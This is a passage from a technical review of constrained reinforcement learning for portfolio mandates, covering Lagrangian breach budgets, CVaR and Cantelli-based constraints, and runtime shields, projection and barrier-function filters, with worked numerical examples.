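Oscillation matters less for a trading policy trained in simulation than for a robot that learns by physical trial and error, because a simulated breach harms nobody. The danger is that training may stop when the policy is over its limit. In the example, a developer who stopped after round 4 would deploy a policy with 22 breach days a year, and one who stopped after round 12 would deploy a policy with 2, though both could say they had trained with a budget of 12 breach days.

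Researchers were still working on this lag in 2026. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) adds a correction whenever the policy is over budget. The more sharply the cost responds to the policy's parameters, the smaller the correction, since a large one would overshoot. Another approach trains a network to set a separate multiplier for each state. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this can make the oscillation worse, partly because the network also penalises safe states that lie close to dangerous ones.

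The added terms also need tuning. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), changing only the derivative gain on a simulated driving task moved the violation rate between 51% and nearly 100%. On a second task, the rate was above 99% at every gain tested. Tuning is harder still when a mandate has several rules. *LOCU* (2026) reports that with several constraints acting on one policy, only a narrow range of gains kept the costs reasonably steady near their limits. None of these tests involved a portfolio, so they show a weakness of the method but not how much it would matter for a fund.

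### Why an expected-cost budget does not suit a mandate

Even a perfectly tuned multiplier enforces only the budget. If a firm sets the budget at 5% of trading days, the policy can breach the mandate on 12 days in a 250-day year and still satisfy its constraint. The compliance department still has to log and explain each breach separately, however good the return. Yıldız and colleagues object to CMDP methods because a budget lets a policy exchange violations for return, which a real mandate does not allow.

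The budget also applies to an average over simulated histories. A policy that never breaches in nine simulated years and breaches on 125 days in the tenth averages 12.5 breaches a year, or 5% of trading days. That tenth year may well be the one in which the market crashes. Many CMDP methods also discount costs the same way they discount rewards. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, a breach on day 250 counts 8% as much as a breach today.

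If the budget is set to zero, the multiplier update no longer works as intended. Costs are never negative, so the multiplier rises after every breach and cannot come down again. A zero budget also violates an assumption in the analysis by Belouadah and colleagues that some policy keeps its cost below the budget by a margin, since no policy can have fewer than zero breaches.

A policy that meets an average limit can still breach a daily one. *Beyond ESG Scores* (Li, Ke and Cao, 2026) set budgets for a portfolio's average exposure to environmental, social and governance risks, and compared ten training methods on 30 US shares. On the worst day of the 2024 test, exposure was 2.36 times the budget for a policy trained without constraints, 1.84 times with a fixed penalty, and 1.81 times with a multiplier. The lowest figure among the ten methods was 1.74 times. In a second test on European shares,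 the multiplier did better than the fixed penalty, but exposure on its worst day was still 4.73 times the budget. These policies may well have met their average budgets, but all of them would have breached a daily limit set at the same level.

### Training on the probability of a permitted action

Yıldız and colleagues instead use rules that depend only on the portfolio weights, so during training a program can calculate how far each action is from the boundary without waiting to observe a cost from the market.

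They tested the idea on ten exchange-traded funds, of which five hold equities, three hold bonds and two hold commodities. A statistical model labels each day as bull, bear or crisis, and the label selects the limits:

| Measurement | Bull | Bear | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration *H* | at most 0.35 | at most 0.28 | at most 0.40 |
| Equities | 40–80% | 15–50% | at most 30% |
| Bonds | 10–40% | 25–60% | at least 30% |
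| Commodities | no minimum | at least 5% | at least 15% |

The policy receives the label along with market data for the current day and the five days before it. Its network outputs a mean action μ, and training adds random noise of size σ so that the policy tries other actions. The program then clips each number in the resulting action to the range 0 to 1 and divides it by their total, so that the portfolio weights add up to 100%.

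The method scores these weights against each rule. If *s*ᵣ is the slack under rule *r*, the joint score for all six rules is

$$P(w)=\prod_r \frac{1+e^{-\beta m}}{1+e^{-\beta\min(s_r,\,m)}},\qquad \beta=50,\quad m=0.02 .$$

A portfolio that satisfies every rule by at least 2 percentage points scores 1. One that is exactly on one limit and well inside the others scores 0.68, and one that is 5 points over that limit instead scores 0.10. Because the score is smooth, it has a gradient that gives the program a direction to move in, which a yes-or-no test would not provide. The margin *m* stops the gradient once the portfolio is 2 points inside a rule. Without it, training would keep pushing the portfolio further from the limit than the mandate requires.

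For each state, the program draws eight actions from the current policy, averages their scores to get $\widehat P$, and adds a safety loss to the usual PPO loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{PPO}}-\kappa\log\widehat P .$$

The weight κ is fixed. Each draw equals the mean μ plus known noise, so the program can calculate how a small change in μ would alter the score. The loss is not part of the reward, so training doesn't discount a breach or average it over a simulated history.

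Once μ is inside the permitted region, the program could raise $\widehat P$ by shrinking σ, which brings the eight draws closer together. Because the same σ applies in every state, exploration would then stop in every state. Yıldız and colleagues prevent this by treating σ as a constant when they calculate the gradient of the safety loss, so the loss can change only μ.

They describe this as promoting compliance directly instead of weighing violations against return. That seems too strong, because the objective is still a weighted sum with a fixed κ and no stated level of compliance. Much of what Ramirez and colleagues say about fixed penalties therefore also applies here.

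### Results from 2021 to 2026

Yıldız and colleagues trained on data from June 2005 to the end of 2020 and tested on data from January 2021 to May 2026. In the test, each policy took its mean action, without noise, and nothing corrected its actions. The figures for learned policies are averages over five training runs with different random seeds. The Sharpe ratio is average return divided by volatility.

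| Portfolio | Breach days | Breach days in crisis regime | Total return | Sharpe ratio | Largest drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no safety term | 96.2% | 100% | 115.7% | 0.76 | 32.2% |
| PPO with regime label | 97.9% | 98.1% | 92.2% | 0.69 | 29.4% |
| PPO with reward penalty | 33.4% | 56.5% | 58.7% | 0.74 | 22.9% |
| Safety loss, κ = 0.15 | 4.8% | 25.2% | 39.8% | 0.60 | 25.4% |
| Equal weights, never changed | 7.2% | 100% | 69.5% | 0.88 | 20.2% |
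| Rule-following allocator | 0% | 0% | 58.1% | 0.80 | 21.1% |

Giving the policy the regime label did not help without the safety loss. The unconstrained policy with the label raised its equity weight from 55% in bull markets to 68% in crises, the opposite of what the mandate requires. With the safety loss, the policy cut its equity weight from 49% in bull markets to 38% in bear markets and 23% in crises. Its remaining breaches were also smaller, with a median depth of 4.6 percentage points, compared with roughly 20 for the unconstrained policies.

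The fall from 33.4% to 4.8% probably overstates the method's advantage over a reward penalty. Yıldız and colleagues report the penalty at only one weight, but tried six values of the weight κ for their own method. The breach rate was 22.9% at the smallest κ, then levelled off at about 5% to 7%. They measured all six on the test years, and 4.8% is the lowest result. They caution against interpreting differences within the plateau, so "about 5 or 6%" is a fairer summary. The plateau also makes it unlikely that a larger κ would remove the remaining breaches.

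The equal-weight portfolio has no training and never reacts to anything, yet it breached on only 7.2% of days, because equal weights happen to satisfy both the bull and the bear rules. It breached on all 97 crisis days in the test and on no others. Training therefore helped most on crisis days, where it cut the breach rate from 100% to about 25%, with large differences between training runs, but it also introduced some breaches on other days. The overall rate depends heavily on how often crises occur. If half the days in a year were crisis days and the rates within each regime stayed the same, the safety-loss policy would breach on about 14% of days.

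Breaches were more frequent just after a change of regime. The policy was slow to sell equities when a crisis began and slow to buy them back afterwards. Yıldız and colleagues attribute about a third of the crisis breaches to delay in the model that detects regimes. This is hard to reconcile with their set-up, in which the policy receives the same label that selects the rules. The rule-following allocator also used that label and had no breaches. The policy's input is a more likely cause, because it still contains mostly old labels for several days after a switch.

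That allocator starts from equal weights and moves them into the region that the current rules permit. It had no breaches and earned more than the safety-loss policy, at a better Sharpe ratio. This was partly because the policy never learned which funds to prefer within each asset class. Its exploration noise was so large that the effect of small changes in the mean was hard to detect. There may also have been little to learn, since the allocation that had worked best within each regime's limits during training returned 31% in the test, compared with the allocator's 58.1%. The test also ignored trading costs and covered a period in which equities did well, which made the policies that ignored the equity cap look better.

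A low breach rate can also come from an easy mandate. Yıldız and colleagues gradually increased the overlap between the regions permitted in the three regimes. Breaches fell to zero, but the policy also almost stopped changing its weights between regimes, because one portfolio now satisfied the limits for all three. They call this a "safe harbor". A client who set different limits for a crisis, expecting the fund to become more defensive, would receive a report showing no breaches even though the portfolio had hardly changed.

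### Which limits can rely on training alone

Training alone can be enough for a soft limit on an average, such as a yearly turnover target or a volatility range like the one Ang and colleagues gave their agents. In these cases, an expected-cost budget matches what the client wants, and an occasional bad week requires an explanation but no emergency sale. The multiplier is preferable to a fixed penalty because the budget stays an explicit number that the firm's risk function can approve. The firm still has to test the policy on new data, since a policy that met its budget in training may miss it in a different market.

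Training cannot guarantee that a policy will stay within the example fund's hard limits. The equity cap is the most favourable case because it depends only on the weights, but even there the best available result is a breach on about one day in twenty. That result is for the mean action only, and violations increase when exploration noise is left on. *Dynamic mean-variance portfolio selection with no-shorting constraints and unknown investment opportunity sets* (2026) allows individual sampled policies to break the ban on short positions, but sends only their mean, which always satisfies the ban, to the market. A firm that deploys a policy trained this way should check that the live system uses the mean.

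The safety loss can't score drawdown, because whether a portfolio stays above the $90m floor depends on tomorrow's prices as well as today's weights. A policy that takes the portfolio's peak value as an input can learn to hold less risk as the floor approaches, but it can't rule out a sudden fall. The price collar and the volume cap apply to individual orders, which an allocation policy doesn't choose.

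Yıldız and colleagues call a runtime check "non-negotiable" in production, but they still argue for training because an unconstrained policy keeps proposing forbidden portfolios, so the portfolio that reaches the market is often far from the one the policy chose. If the policy breaches on 5% of days, the check rarely intervenes, and the portfolios in the firm's tests of the policy are close to those it will actually trade. The fund's remaining limit, on CVaR, is soft and therefore better suited to training, but it needs a different objective because a budget on average cost doesn't control the size of the worst losses.

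## Limiting rare large losses

The example fund's mandate limits its one-day 97.5% CVaR, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days, to 2% of its value, or $1.84m. A limit on average cost, volatility or VaR can't do the same job, because two portfolios can match on all of these and still lose very different amounts on their worst days. Here are 1,000 days of two invented portfolios, with daily results in $m:

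| | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| Small gains | 620 days at +0.4 | 710 days at +0.3 |
| Small losses | 280 days at −0.4 | 190 days at −0.3 |
| Bad days | 75 days at −1.0 | 75 days at −1.0 |
| Worst days | 25 days at −1.2 | 25 days at −2.0 |

A and B both gain $31,000 a day on average, with a daily volatility of about $0.50m. Both have a 97.5% VaR of $1.0m, since each loses more than that on 25 days in 1,000, and a training cost of 1 for every such day would give them the same total. But A's CVaR is $1.2m and B's is $2.0m, so B breaches the CVaR limit. B is rather like an insurance seller, with frequent small gains and an occasional large loss. In *Value-at-risk versus expected shortfall* (expected shortfall is another name for CVaR), Yamai and Yoshiba (2005) call VaR's failure to reflect such losses "tail risk". If B's average gain were slightly higher than A's, training for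 return under a VaR limit would push a policy towards B.

### The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula

Calculating CVaR directly means sorting the losses, finding the VaR and averaging everything beyond it. This is awkward in training because the VaR moves whenever the policy changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula that puts a free threshold ν in its place:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\,L-\nu)\big]\Big\}.$$

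In this example, the ten equally likely losses in $m, with gains as negative numbers, are −0.6, −0.4, −0.3, −0.1, 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0. At 80% confidence, the tail is the two largest losses, which average $1.5m. The formula divides the summed excesses by ten for the average and by 0.2 for the tail share, which is the same as multiplying them by 0.5.

| Threshold ν | Sum of excesses over ν | ν + 0.5 × sum |
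|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 2.00 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 1.60 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.50 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.75 |

The minimum is the CVaR, and the lowest threshold that reaches it, 0.5, is the VaR. Raising ν by one cent adds a cent to the first term and takes a cent off every excess. As long as more than 20% of the losses exceed ν, the reduction is larger than the increase, so the minimum comes where that share falls to 20%.

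For any fixed threshold ν, the expression is an ordinary average, which reinforcement learning can handle. A poor choice of ν can only make the result too high, so using one in training makes the constraint stricter than intended.

### A CVaR constraint in training

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, put this formula inside the Lagrangian method used for average-cost budgets. Let *Z* be the total loss over one simulated history, such as a year of trading, and *d* the limit on its CVaR. In the notation used for budgets, training looks for the policy parameters θ and threshold ν that maximise

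$$\mathcal L=J(\theta)-\lambda\Big(\nu+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\,Z-\nu)\big]-d\Big),$$

while the multiplier λ ≥ 0 moves to minimise it. Each round simulates a batch of histories under the current policy and then makes three updates:

- The threshold rises if more than a share 1 − α of the histories lost more than ν, and falls if fewer did. With 1,000 histories at 97.5%, it settles where 25 exceed it.
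- The policy follows an ordinary policy gradient, except that the score of each history is its reward minus λ/(1 − α) times its loss beyond ν. At 97.5%, every dollar beyond the threshold counts 40λ.
- The multiplier moves as it does for a budget, with the estimated CVaR in place of the average cost.

The algorithm updates the threshold with the largest step size, the policy with a smaller one, and the multiplier with the smallest. This keeps the threshold nearly correct at each policy update and lets the policy nearly settle before the multiplier changes much.

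The policy also needs a new input, the threshold ν minus the loss so far. Suppose ν is $5m for the year. A fund that has lost $1m by October can lose another $1m without any charge. A fund with the same holdings that has already lost $4.9m would incur the charge on $0.9m of that further loss. Chow and colleagues therefore add the new input to the state, and apply the charge at the end of the history if it is negative. With ν and λ fixed, the problem is then an ordinary Markov decision process again. They credit Bäuerle and Ott (2011) with showing that the policy needs no other information about the past except the date.

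A conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) constraint penalises every extra dollar of loss beyond the threshold, which matters for a policy that is already deep in losses. A constraint on the probability of a breach adds no penalty for further losses after the breach, so training can favour a gamble to get back under the limit.

Chow and colleagues prove that training converges, but only to a locally optimal policy, one that no small change improves. Their proof also requires that some policy satisfies the constraint with some margin. They tested the method on an optimal-stopping problem and on recommending advertisements, so their results don't show how well it works on market data.

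### Daily tail risk and the risk of the whole year

Chow and colleagues constrain the total loss over a history, whereas the example fund's mandate limits each day's CVaR. Xia and Glynn (2022) argue in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run CVaR Criterion* that investors may care about both, because many now check a portfolio monthly or even daily and will not tolerate wild swings, even if the final result is good.

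Gelissen and Yuan (2026), in *Data-Driven Dynamic Portfolio Selection with Vine Copula Simulation and Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy with a separate CVaR penalty for each period. Each month the reward is the gain in the investor's utility minus 0.05 times the 95% CVaR of the coming month's loss. Their vine copula, a model of how several assets move together that is built up from pairs, covers US and Chinese equities and gold. *FR-LUX* (2025) also offers a CVaR penalty on each period's loss. Gelissen and Yuan note that a sum of such penalties differs from the CVaR of the total loss over all periods.

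The two can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose each of two days independently has a 10% chance of a market shock, and nothing happens otherwise. Policy C holds a position that loses $1.3m in a shock, and sells everything after a loss. Policy D holds a position that loses $1m in a shock, but quadruples it after a loss to win the money back. At 90% confidence, each day's CVaR is the loss in a shock.

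| | Policy C (cuts after a loss) | Policy D (quadruples after a loss) |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 CVaR | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Expected day 2 CVaR | 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17 | 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 4.0 = 1.3 |
| Sum of daily charges | 2.47 | 2.30 |
| CVaR of the two-day loss | 1.3 | 1.4 |

D does better than C under the daily charges but worse on two-day CVaR. D's worst case, a $5m loss, has a probability of only 1%, but it makes up a tenth of the two-day tail. The daily charge for the quadrupled position is large, but training averages it over all histories, and only one in ten includes that position.

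A daily limit would have affected D differently from a daily charge. If the mandate had capped one-day CVaR at $2m and somebody had checked it on the morning after the loss, the quadrupled position would have exceeded the cap. Gelissen and Yuan's charge is also quite small. A portfolio with a monthly CVaR of 5% incurs a charge of 0.0025, which an extra monthly return of 0.25 percentage points offsets at the starting level of wealth.

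A third way to combine the days applies CVaR on the first day to that day's loss plus the CVaR still to come. In the example, this method gives 1.3 for C and 5.0 for D, because it compounds one bad tail with the next. That strongly deters doubling up, though a client might find it odd that an event with a 1% probability determines the whole figure at 90% confidence. *Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning* (2026) builds on dynamic risk measures of this family for cryptocurrency trading.

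### Too few bad days

A year of daily data contains only about six tail days at 97.5% confidence, so any CVaR estimate from it is uncertain. If daily losses were independent and normally distributed, the standard error from 250 days would be about 9% of the CVaR. If they followed a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has much fatter tails, it would be about 29%. Using 1,000 days, which contain 25 tail days, would halve either figure.

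Even these figures assume that the sample resembles the market. Suppose the example fund's returns are normal except for a crash that occurs on average one day in 500 and costs the fund 12% of its value. The fund's true CVaR is then about 2.1%, just over its limit. But 61% of one-year samples contain no crash and give an estimate of around 1.2%, while a sample with one crash gives about 3%. A risk team using a single year of data would therefore nearly always substantially underestimate or overestimate the CVaR.

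Yamai and Yoshiba (2002) found that CVaR needs a larger sample than VaR to reach the same accuracy. Danielsson and Zhou (2017), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, likewise found VaR more accurate, and both measures extremely uncertain in small samples. According to Chief Investment Officer's *How Well Do You Measure Risk?*, this held even when they compared CVaR at 97.5% with VaR at 99%, the pairing in the Basel III bank rules. Using more history has a drawback, because new instruments and structural breaks make older data less relevant. In a VoxEU column, Danielsson and Zhou give this as the reason samples typically cover one to five years.

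This is an argument for VaR, but it is weaker when a learned policy chooses the portfolio. Danielsson and Zhou also found that a bank can easily underreport VaR on purpose without violating regulations. A policy trained for return under a VaR limit can exploit the same weakness without anyone intending it, by moving its losses beyond the threshold as portfolio B does. CVaR is noisier but harder to exploit in this way. A firm can allow for some of the noise by training the policy to a CVaR limit of, say, 1.5% when the mandate's limit is 2%.

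The shortage also slows training. Of 1,000 simulated histories, only about 25 lie beyond the threshold and contribute to the gradient of the CVaR term. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) describes such training as sample-inefficient and examines ways to learn from the other histories too.

One remedy is to sample bad outcomes more often. *Tail-Safe Hedging* (2025) does this with a network that predicts the whole distribution of a hedge's losses and a controller that draws more training samples from the tail of that distribution. The program generally has to correct for this oversampling. If half the training days come from the worst 2.5%, those days appear 20 times too often, and each should count for a twentieth as much in the estimate. Without the correction, the policy learns as if half of all days were that bad. Oversampling makes better use of the tail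 data but adds no new crashes. When a network generates the samples, they also depend on its estimate of the tail, where it had the least data.

Another remedy is to simulate more months than the historical record contains. At every decision, Gelissen and Yuan draw 512 possible months from their copula model and average the 26 largest losses, which is many more large losses than their 114 months of training history could supply. But the model takes each asset's simulated monthly return from the quantiles of those same 114 months. It can produce new combinations of bad months, such as equities and gold falling together, but it can hardly make any single asset fall further than it did in the training history. The simulated average for each asset's worst 5% of months was close to the historical one, which confirms that the simulator reproduces the past.

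Their results provide little evidence about whether the charge limits large losses. The test covered 22 months, which should contain about one month from the worst 5%, and the comparisons varied the training data and policy inputs but never removed the charge. Adding simulated months to the historical training data cut turnover by 41.5%, but the largest drawdown was 5.8%, compared with 4.8% for policies trained on historical months alone.

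Developers can also train and test a policy on simulated disasters. In a synthetic portfolio example, *OrderGrad* (2026) subtracts between 50 and 70 percentage points from a high-yield asset's return in a rare event, then tests the policy with a higher disaster probability than in training. This is a sensible test because nobody knows the true probability. At a firm, the people outside the trading desk who set the rest of the CVaR model should also choose the disaster's probability and size.

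### Limits on the probability of a breach

Some clients prefer to limit the probability of a bad outcome, for example a 5% chance that the fund ends the month below its $90m drawdown floor. Turning volatility into such a probability usually requires a distribution. Cantelli's inequality doesn't. For any loss *L* with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and any *k* > 0,

$$P(L\ge \mu+k\sigma)\le\frac{1}{1+k^2}.$$

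A gap of *k* = √(1/ε − 1) standard deviations between the mean and the limit is enough to keep the probability at or below ε. For ε = 5%, *k* is √19, or about 4.36. Under a normal distribution, 1.645 would be enough.

The fund is $2m above its floor, and at its present weights its monthly volatility is about $2.15m. If its expected return is zero, the fund would have to shrink its risky positions to 57% of their present size to meet the 5% limit under a normal distribution, and to 21% under Cantelli's inequality. No bound that uses only the mean and standard deviation can be tighter than Cantelli's, because some distribution with those values always reaches it.

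The inequality holds for every distribution, but it requires the true mean and standard deviation, which a firm has to estimate. In the market with a crash every 500 days, the fund's true daily volatility is 0.74%, but 61% of one-year samples contain no crash, and a firm using one of them would estimate about 0.51%.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, turn the inequality into a training method called Canary. With μ and σ now describing the total cost of a history and ℓ the limit on that cost, it requires

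$$\Big(\frac1\varepsilon-1\Big)\sigma^2\le(\ell-\mu)^2,\qquad \mu\le\ell .$$

Canary's main argument for constraining the mean and standard deviation of cost is that their estimates are less noisy. These estimates use every history that incurs a cost, whereas at ε = 2% an estimate of CVaR uses only the worst 20 of 1,000 histories, and a count of breaches uses even fewer once the policy is safe. To calculate the variance step by step, Canary must include the cost so far in the state, as a CVaR constraint also requires.

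Tangri and Calliess tested the methods on three simulated tasks, none involving a market: a walking robot with a limited battery (EcoAnt), a robot that steers around hazards (PointGoal) and a small grid with icy tiles (IcyLake). Each method had to keep the probability of exceeding the cost limit at or below 2%, and they trained each one 30 times with different random seeds. The table gives the share of training runs whose average probability of exceeding the cost limit, over the second half of training, was at or below 2%.

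| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 100% | 87% | 87% |
| CVaR constraint, small-step updates (CVaR-CPO) | 0% | 87% | 53% |
| CVaR constraint, PPO with a multiplier | 3% | 47% | 0% |
| Constraint on the count of breaches (CPO) | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| PPO, no constraint | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Tangri and Calliess conclude that only Canary reliably satisfied the constraint in every environment. Canary did best overall, but it tied with CVaR-CPO on PointGoal, and on two of the three tasks four of 30 runs still missed the limit. A firm that trains and deploys a single policy would want a lower failure rate, or at least a test that identifies the runs that miss the limit. Canary also earned about 30% to 40% less reward than CVaR-CPO.

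On the two robot tasks, Canary didn't satisfy its constraint. A 2% limit on the breach rate requires the mean cost to be seven standard deviations below the cost limit, but the gap typically settled at 6.1 on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal. At those distances, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the breach rate is at most 2.6% and 3.8%. The measured rates were lower, at 0.2% and 1.1%, because the actual costs were less extreme than the worst distribution the inequality allows for.

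They were still far more extreme than a normal distribution would predict. At the same distances, it gives breach probabilities of around one in a billion and one in ten million. On EcoAnt, the actual breach rate was about two million times the predicted rate. A risk team that relies on the 1.645 figure also assumes a normal tail, though for market losses rather than robot costs.

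## Enforcing limits on each order before it is sent

Training reduces breaches but doesn't eliminate them, so software has to check the policy's proposed action before anything reaches the market. The software turns the proposed action into the executed action, the one the firm sends. Developers can build the policy so that it only outputs permitted portfolios, add a shield that clips or blocks forbidden actions, or solve a small optimisation problem to find the permitted action nearest to the proposed one.

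### Building the limit into the policy

Many portfolio policies can't borrow or sell short because their last layer produces positive weights that add up to 100%. Winkel and colleagues extend this approach to limits on groups of assets by rewriting each cap on a group as a minimum for the remaining assets. For the example fund's 60% equity cap, the network splits 40% of the fund between bonds and gold, then splits the other 60% among all three assets. Equities therefore can't exceed 60%, and the network can still produce every portfolio that the cap permits.

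Two overlapping limits are harder to enforce. If the client also wants at least 65% in equities and gold together, the two floors add up to 105%, so the fund needs at least 5% in gold. The network allocates that 5% first, then splits 35% between bonds and gold to meet the 40% floor on those two assets. If it puts 30% in bonds and 5% in gold, the fund has 10% in gold, which also counts towards the 65%. Only 55% more has to go into equities and gold, and the last 5% can go into any asset. The network chooses the shares in order because each one depends on the earlier choices.

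Winkel and colleagues compared this design with three methods that penalise breaches, using 100 random pairs of limits on portfolios of 12 Nasdaq shares and cash. In a simulated market fitted to prices from 2010 to 2020, this design returned an average of 32.7% a year, compared with 30.5% for the best penalty method. On real prices from 2021, they returned 55.2% and 52.2%, but the 95% intervals overlap. The 2021 test also covers only one year, and the market was strong: portfolios picked at random from those the limits allowed returned 33.3%.

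The design handles at most two group limits, so it couldn't implement the six-rule mandate that Yıldız and colleagues used. It also makes the policy depend on the mandate. For example, if the client lowers the equity cap to 50%, the same network outputs produce different portfolios, so the firm has to test the policy again.

### Clipping and blocking

A shield restricts a policy's actions without changing the policy. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey in *Communications of the ACM*, distinguishes shields that act before the policy chooses an action from those that act afterwards. The first kind gives the policy a list of permitted actions, which suits an execution policy with few options, such as one that only chooses how aggressively to trade. Some versions of PPO accept such a list. The second kind replaces any forbidden action the policy chooses, and a firm can add it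 to almost any policy.

The simplest replacement for a blocked order is no trade. If a shield blocks Tuesday's move to 65/25/10, the fund stays at 55/35/10 and gets none of the extra equities the cap allows. Clipping the order instead keeps the permitted part of the move. When the limits apply to separate numbers, such as an order's size and price, clipping each number gives the nearest permitted order.

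Portfolio weights are harder to clip because they have to add up to 100%. Suppose the policy proposes 75/20/5, with 75% in equities, and the cap on equities is 60%. Cutting equities to 60% leaves a total of 85%. If the program then divides every weight by that total, equities rise back to 70.6%, more than 10 points above the cap.

The survey describes how to compute a shield that also accounts for what could happen after the next order. The program marks every state that breaches a limit, then marks every state from which the environment can force a breach whatever the policy does, and repeats the second step until there are none left to add. The shield permits only actions that keep the system out of the marked states. This would catch problems that a check of today's weights misses, such as a holding of thinly traded shares that would take thirteen days to reduce.

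The method assumes the worst the environment could do. For a drawdown limit, the worst case is a market that falls by any amount overnight, so almost any holding of equities is dangerous and the shield would keep the fund close to cash. The survey's alternative is to permit an action if the probability of a breach within a set number of steps stays within a threshold, assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards. But this shield doesn't account for the risks already taken. Suppose a position has a 5% chance of breaching the drawdown limit each day, and the threshold is 5%. The shield permits the position today because the fund could move to cash tomorrow, and permits it again tomorrow for the same reason. If the fund holds the position for 20 days and the days are independent, the chance of a breach is 64%.

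### Finding the nearest permitted portfolio

An optimiser can adjust all the weights at once. Let *p* be the proposed weights (75/20/5) and *w* the executed ones, with subscripts for equities, bonds and gold. The problem is

$$\min_w\ \tfrac12\sum_i (w_i-p_i)^2\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i w_i=1,\quad w_E\le 0.60 .$$

(The ban on short positions makes no difference here.) With a multiplier η for the total and λ ≥ 0 for the cap, setting the derivatives to zero gives

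$$w_E=0.75-\eta-\lambda,\qquad w_B=0.20-\eta,\qquad w_G=0.05-\eta .$$

The proposed equity weight is over the cap, so the solution has *w*_E = 0.60. Bonds and gold must then add up to 0.40, which means 0.25 − 2η = 0.40 and η = −0.075. Bonds and gold each gain 7.5 percentage points, and the executed portfolio is 60/27.5/12.5. The equation for equities gives λ = 0.75 − 0.60 + 0.075 = 0.225.

The multiplier is the rate at which the objective would fall if the cap were raised slightly. It is zero for a proposal that complies, and for this cap it is 1.5 times the excess over 60%. *Breaking the Dimensional Barrier for Constrained Dynamic Portfolio Choice* (Jeon, Huh and colleagues, 2025) describes multipliers as shadow prices, which measure the investor's loss from a limit. That interpretation requires an objective expressed in terms of the investor's utility. Here the objective is a squared distance,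 so the multiplier of 0.225 reflects how far the proposal exceeds the cap and does not measure lost return.

Which compliant portfolio is "nearest" also depends on how distance is measured. The formula treats a one-point change in gold and a one-point change in bonds as equally large, so the fund ends up with 12.5% in gold, two and a half times the share the policy proposed. If squared changes in gold count four times as much as those in bonds, the result is 60/32/8. Both portfolios comply with the limits, so the risk function should approve the distance measure as well as the limits.

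Whichever measure is used, the optimiser moves a proposal that breaches the cap exactly onto the cap, so a firm that wants to avoid passive breaches should give the optimiser the lower figure of 57.7%. The firm can also add other limits to the same problem. For example, adding a 10% cap on gold changes the answer to 60/30/10.

The nearest permitted portfolio need not be the best one. Jeon and colleagues look for the best one directly, by choosing weights and consumption that maximise

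$$\text{(expected utility term)}+\epsilon\sum_j \log s_j ,$$

where *s*ⱼ is the slack under limit *j* and ε is a small positive number. The logarithm falls without bound as the slack approaches zero, so the solution always stays strictly inside the limits. They call their method "projected", a word that usually refers to the nearest point, but they say explicitly that they mean something else. The method worked with 100 assets under a ban on short sales. However, its market has constant expected returns and covariances, and it assumes that some choice always satisfies every limit with room to spare.

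### Barrier functions

To enforce a drawdown limit before the market moves, a filter needs a rule for how much of the remaining room today's positions may put at risk. A *barrier function* *h*(*x*) measures that room in state *x*. It is non-negative while the fund respects the limit. The barrier condition is

$$h(x_{t+1})\ \ge\ (1-\kappa)\,h(x_t),\qquad 0<\kappa\le 1 .$$

If *h* starts at zero or above and the condition holds at every step, *h* never becomes negative. The number κ is the largest share of the room that the fund may use in one step.

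The example fund is worth $92m and its floor is $90m, so *h* is $2m. Suppose the filter is set to limit the loss on a day when equities fall 2% and nothing else moves. With κ = 0.5, the fund may lose $1m on such a day, so it may hold at most $50m of equities, or 54% of its value. If it loses that $1m, *h* falls to $1m, the permitted loss to $0.5m and the maximum equity holding to $25m. With κ = 1, the fund could stay fully invested until just before it reached the floor. A smaller κ makes the fund reduce risk earlier and more gradually.

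The calculation may not protect the fund if the market falls further than on the planned bad day. If equities fell 5% while the fund held $50m of them, it would lose $2.5m and drop below the floor, even though it had satisfied the condition that morning.

### The filter in *Tail-Safe Hedging*

*Tail-Safe Hedging* combines a nearest-action optimiser with barrier conditions. Its policy hedges a simulated book of S&P 500 and VIX positions (the VIX is an index of expected share-price volatility). At each step the policy proposes a trade *u*°, and the filter solves

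$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{u,\ \zeta\ge 0}\quad & \tfrac12 (u-u^{\circ})^\top H\,(u-u^{\circ})+c^\top u+\rho\sum_i\zeta_i\\
\text{subject to}\quad & h_i\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\ \ge\ (1-\kappa_i)\,h_i(x)-\zeta_i\quad\text{for each barrier } i,\\
& e(x,u)^\top M\,e(x,u)\ \le\ b_{\max},\\
& u_{\min}\le u\le u_{\max},\qquad \lVert u-u_{\text{prev}}\rVert\le r_{\max},\\
& \min_j\ u^\top v_j(x)\ \ge\ \delta .
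\end{aligned}$$

The matrix *H* defines the distance, and *c* is the cost of trading. Because of *c*, the filter slightly changes even a proposal that already meets the constraints. The predicted next state is *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, assumed to be linear in the trade. The second constraint keeps *e*, the gap between the book's exposure and its target, inside a band. The third line limits the size of each trade and how much it may differ from the previous one. The last line is a gate that requires the trade to agree with each of several signals *v*ⱼ by at least δ.

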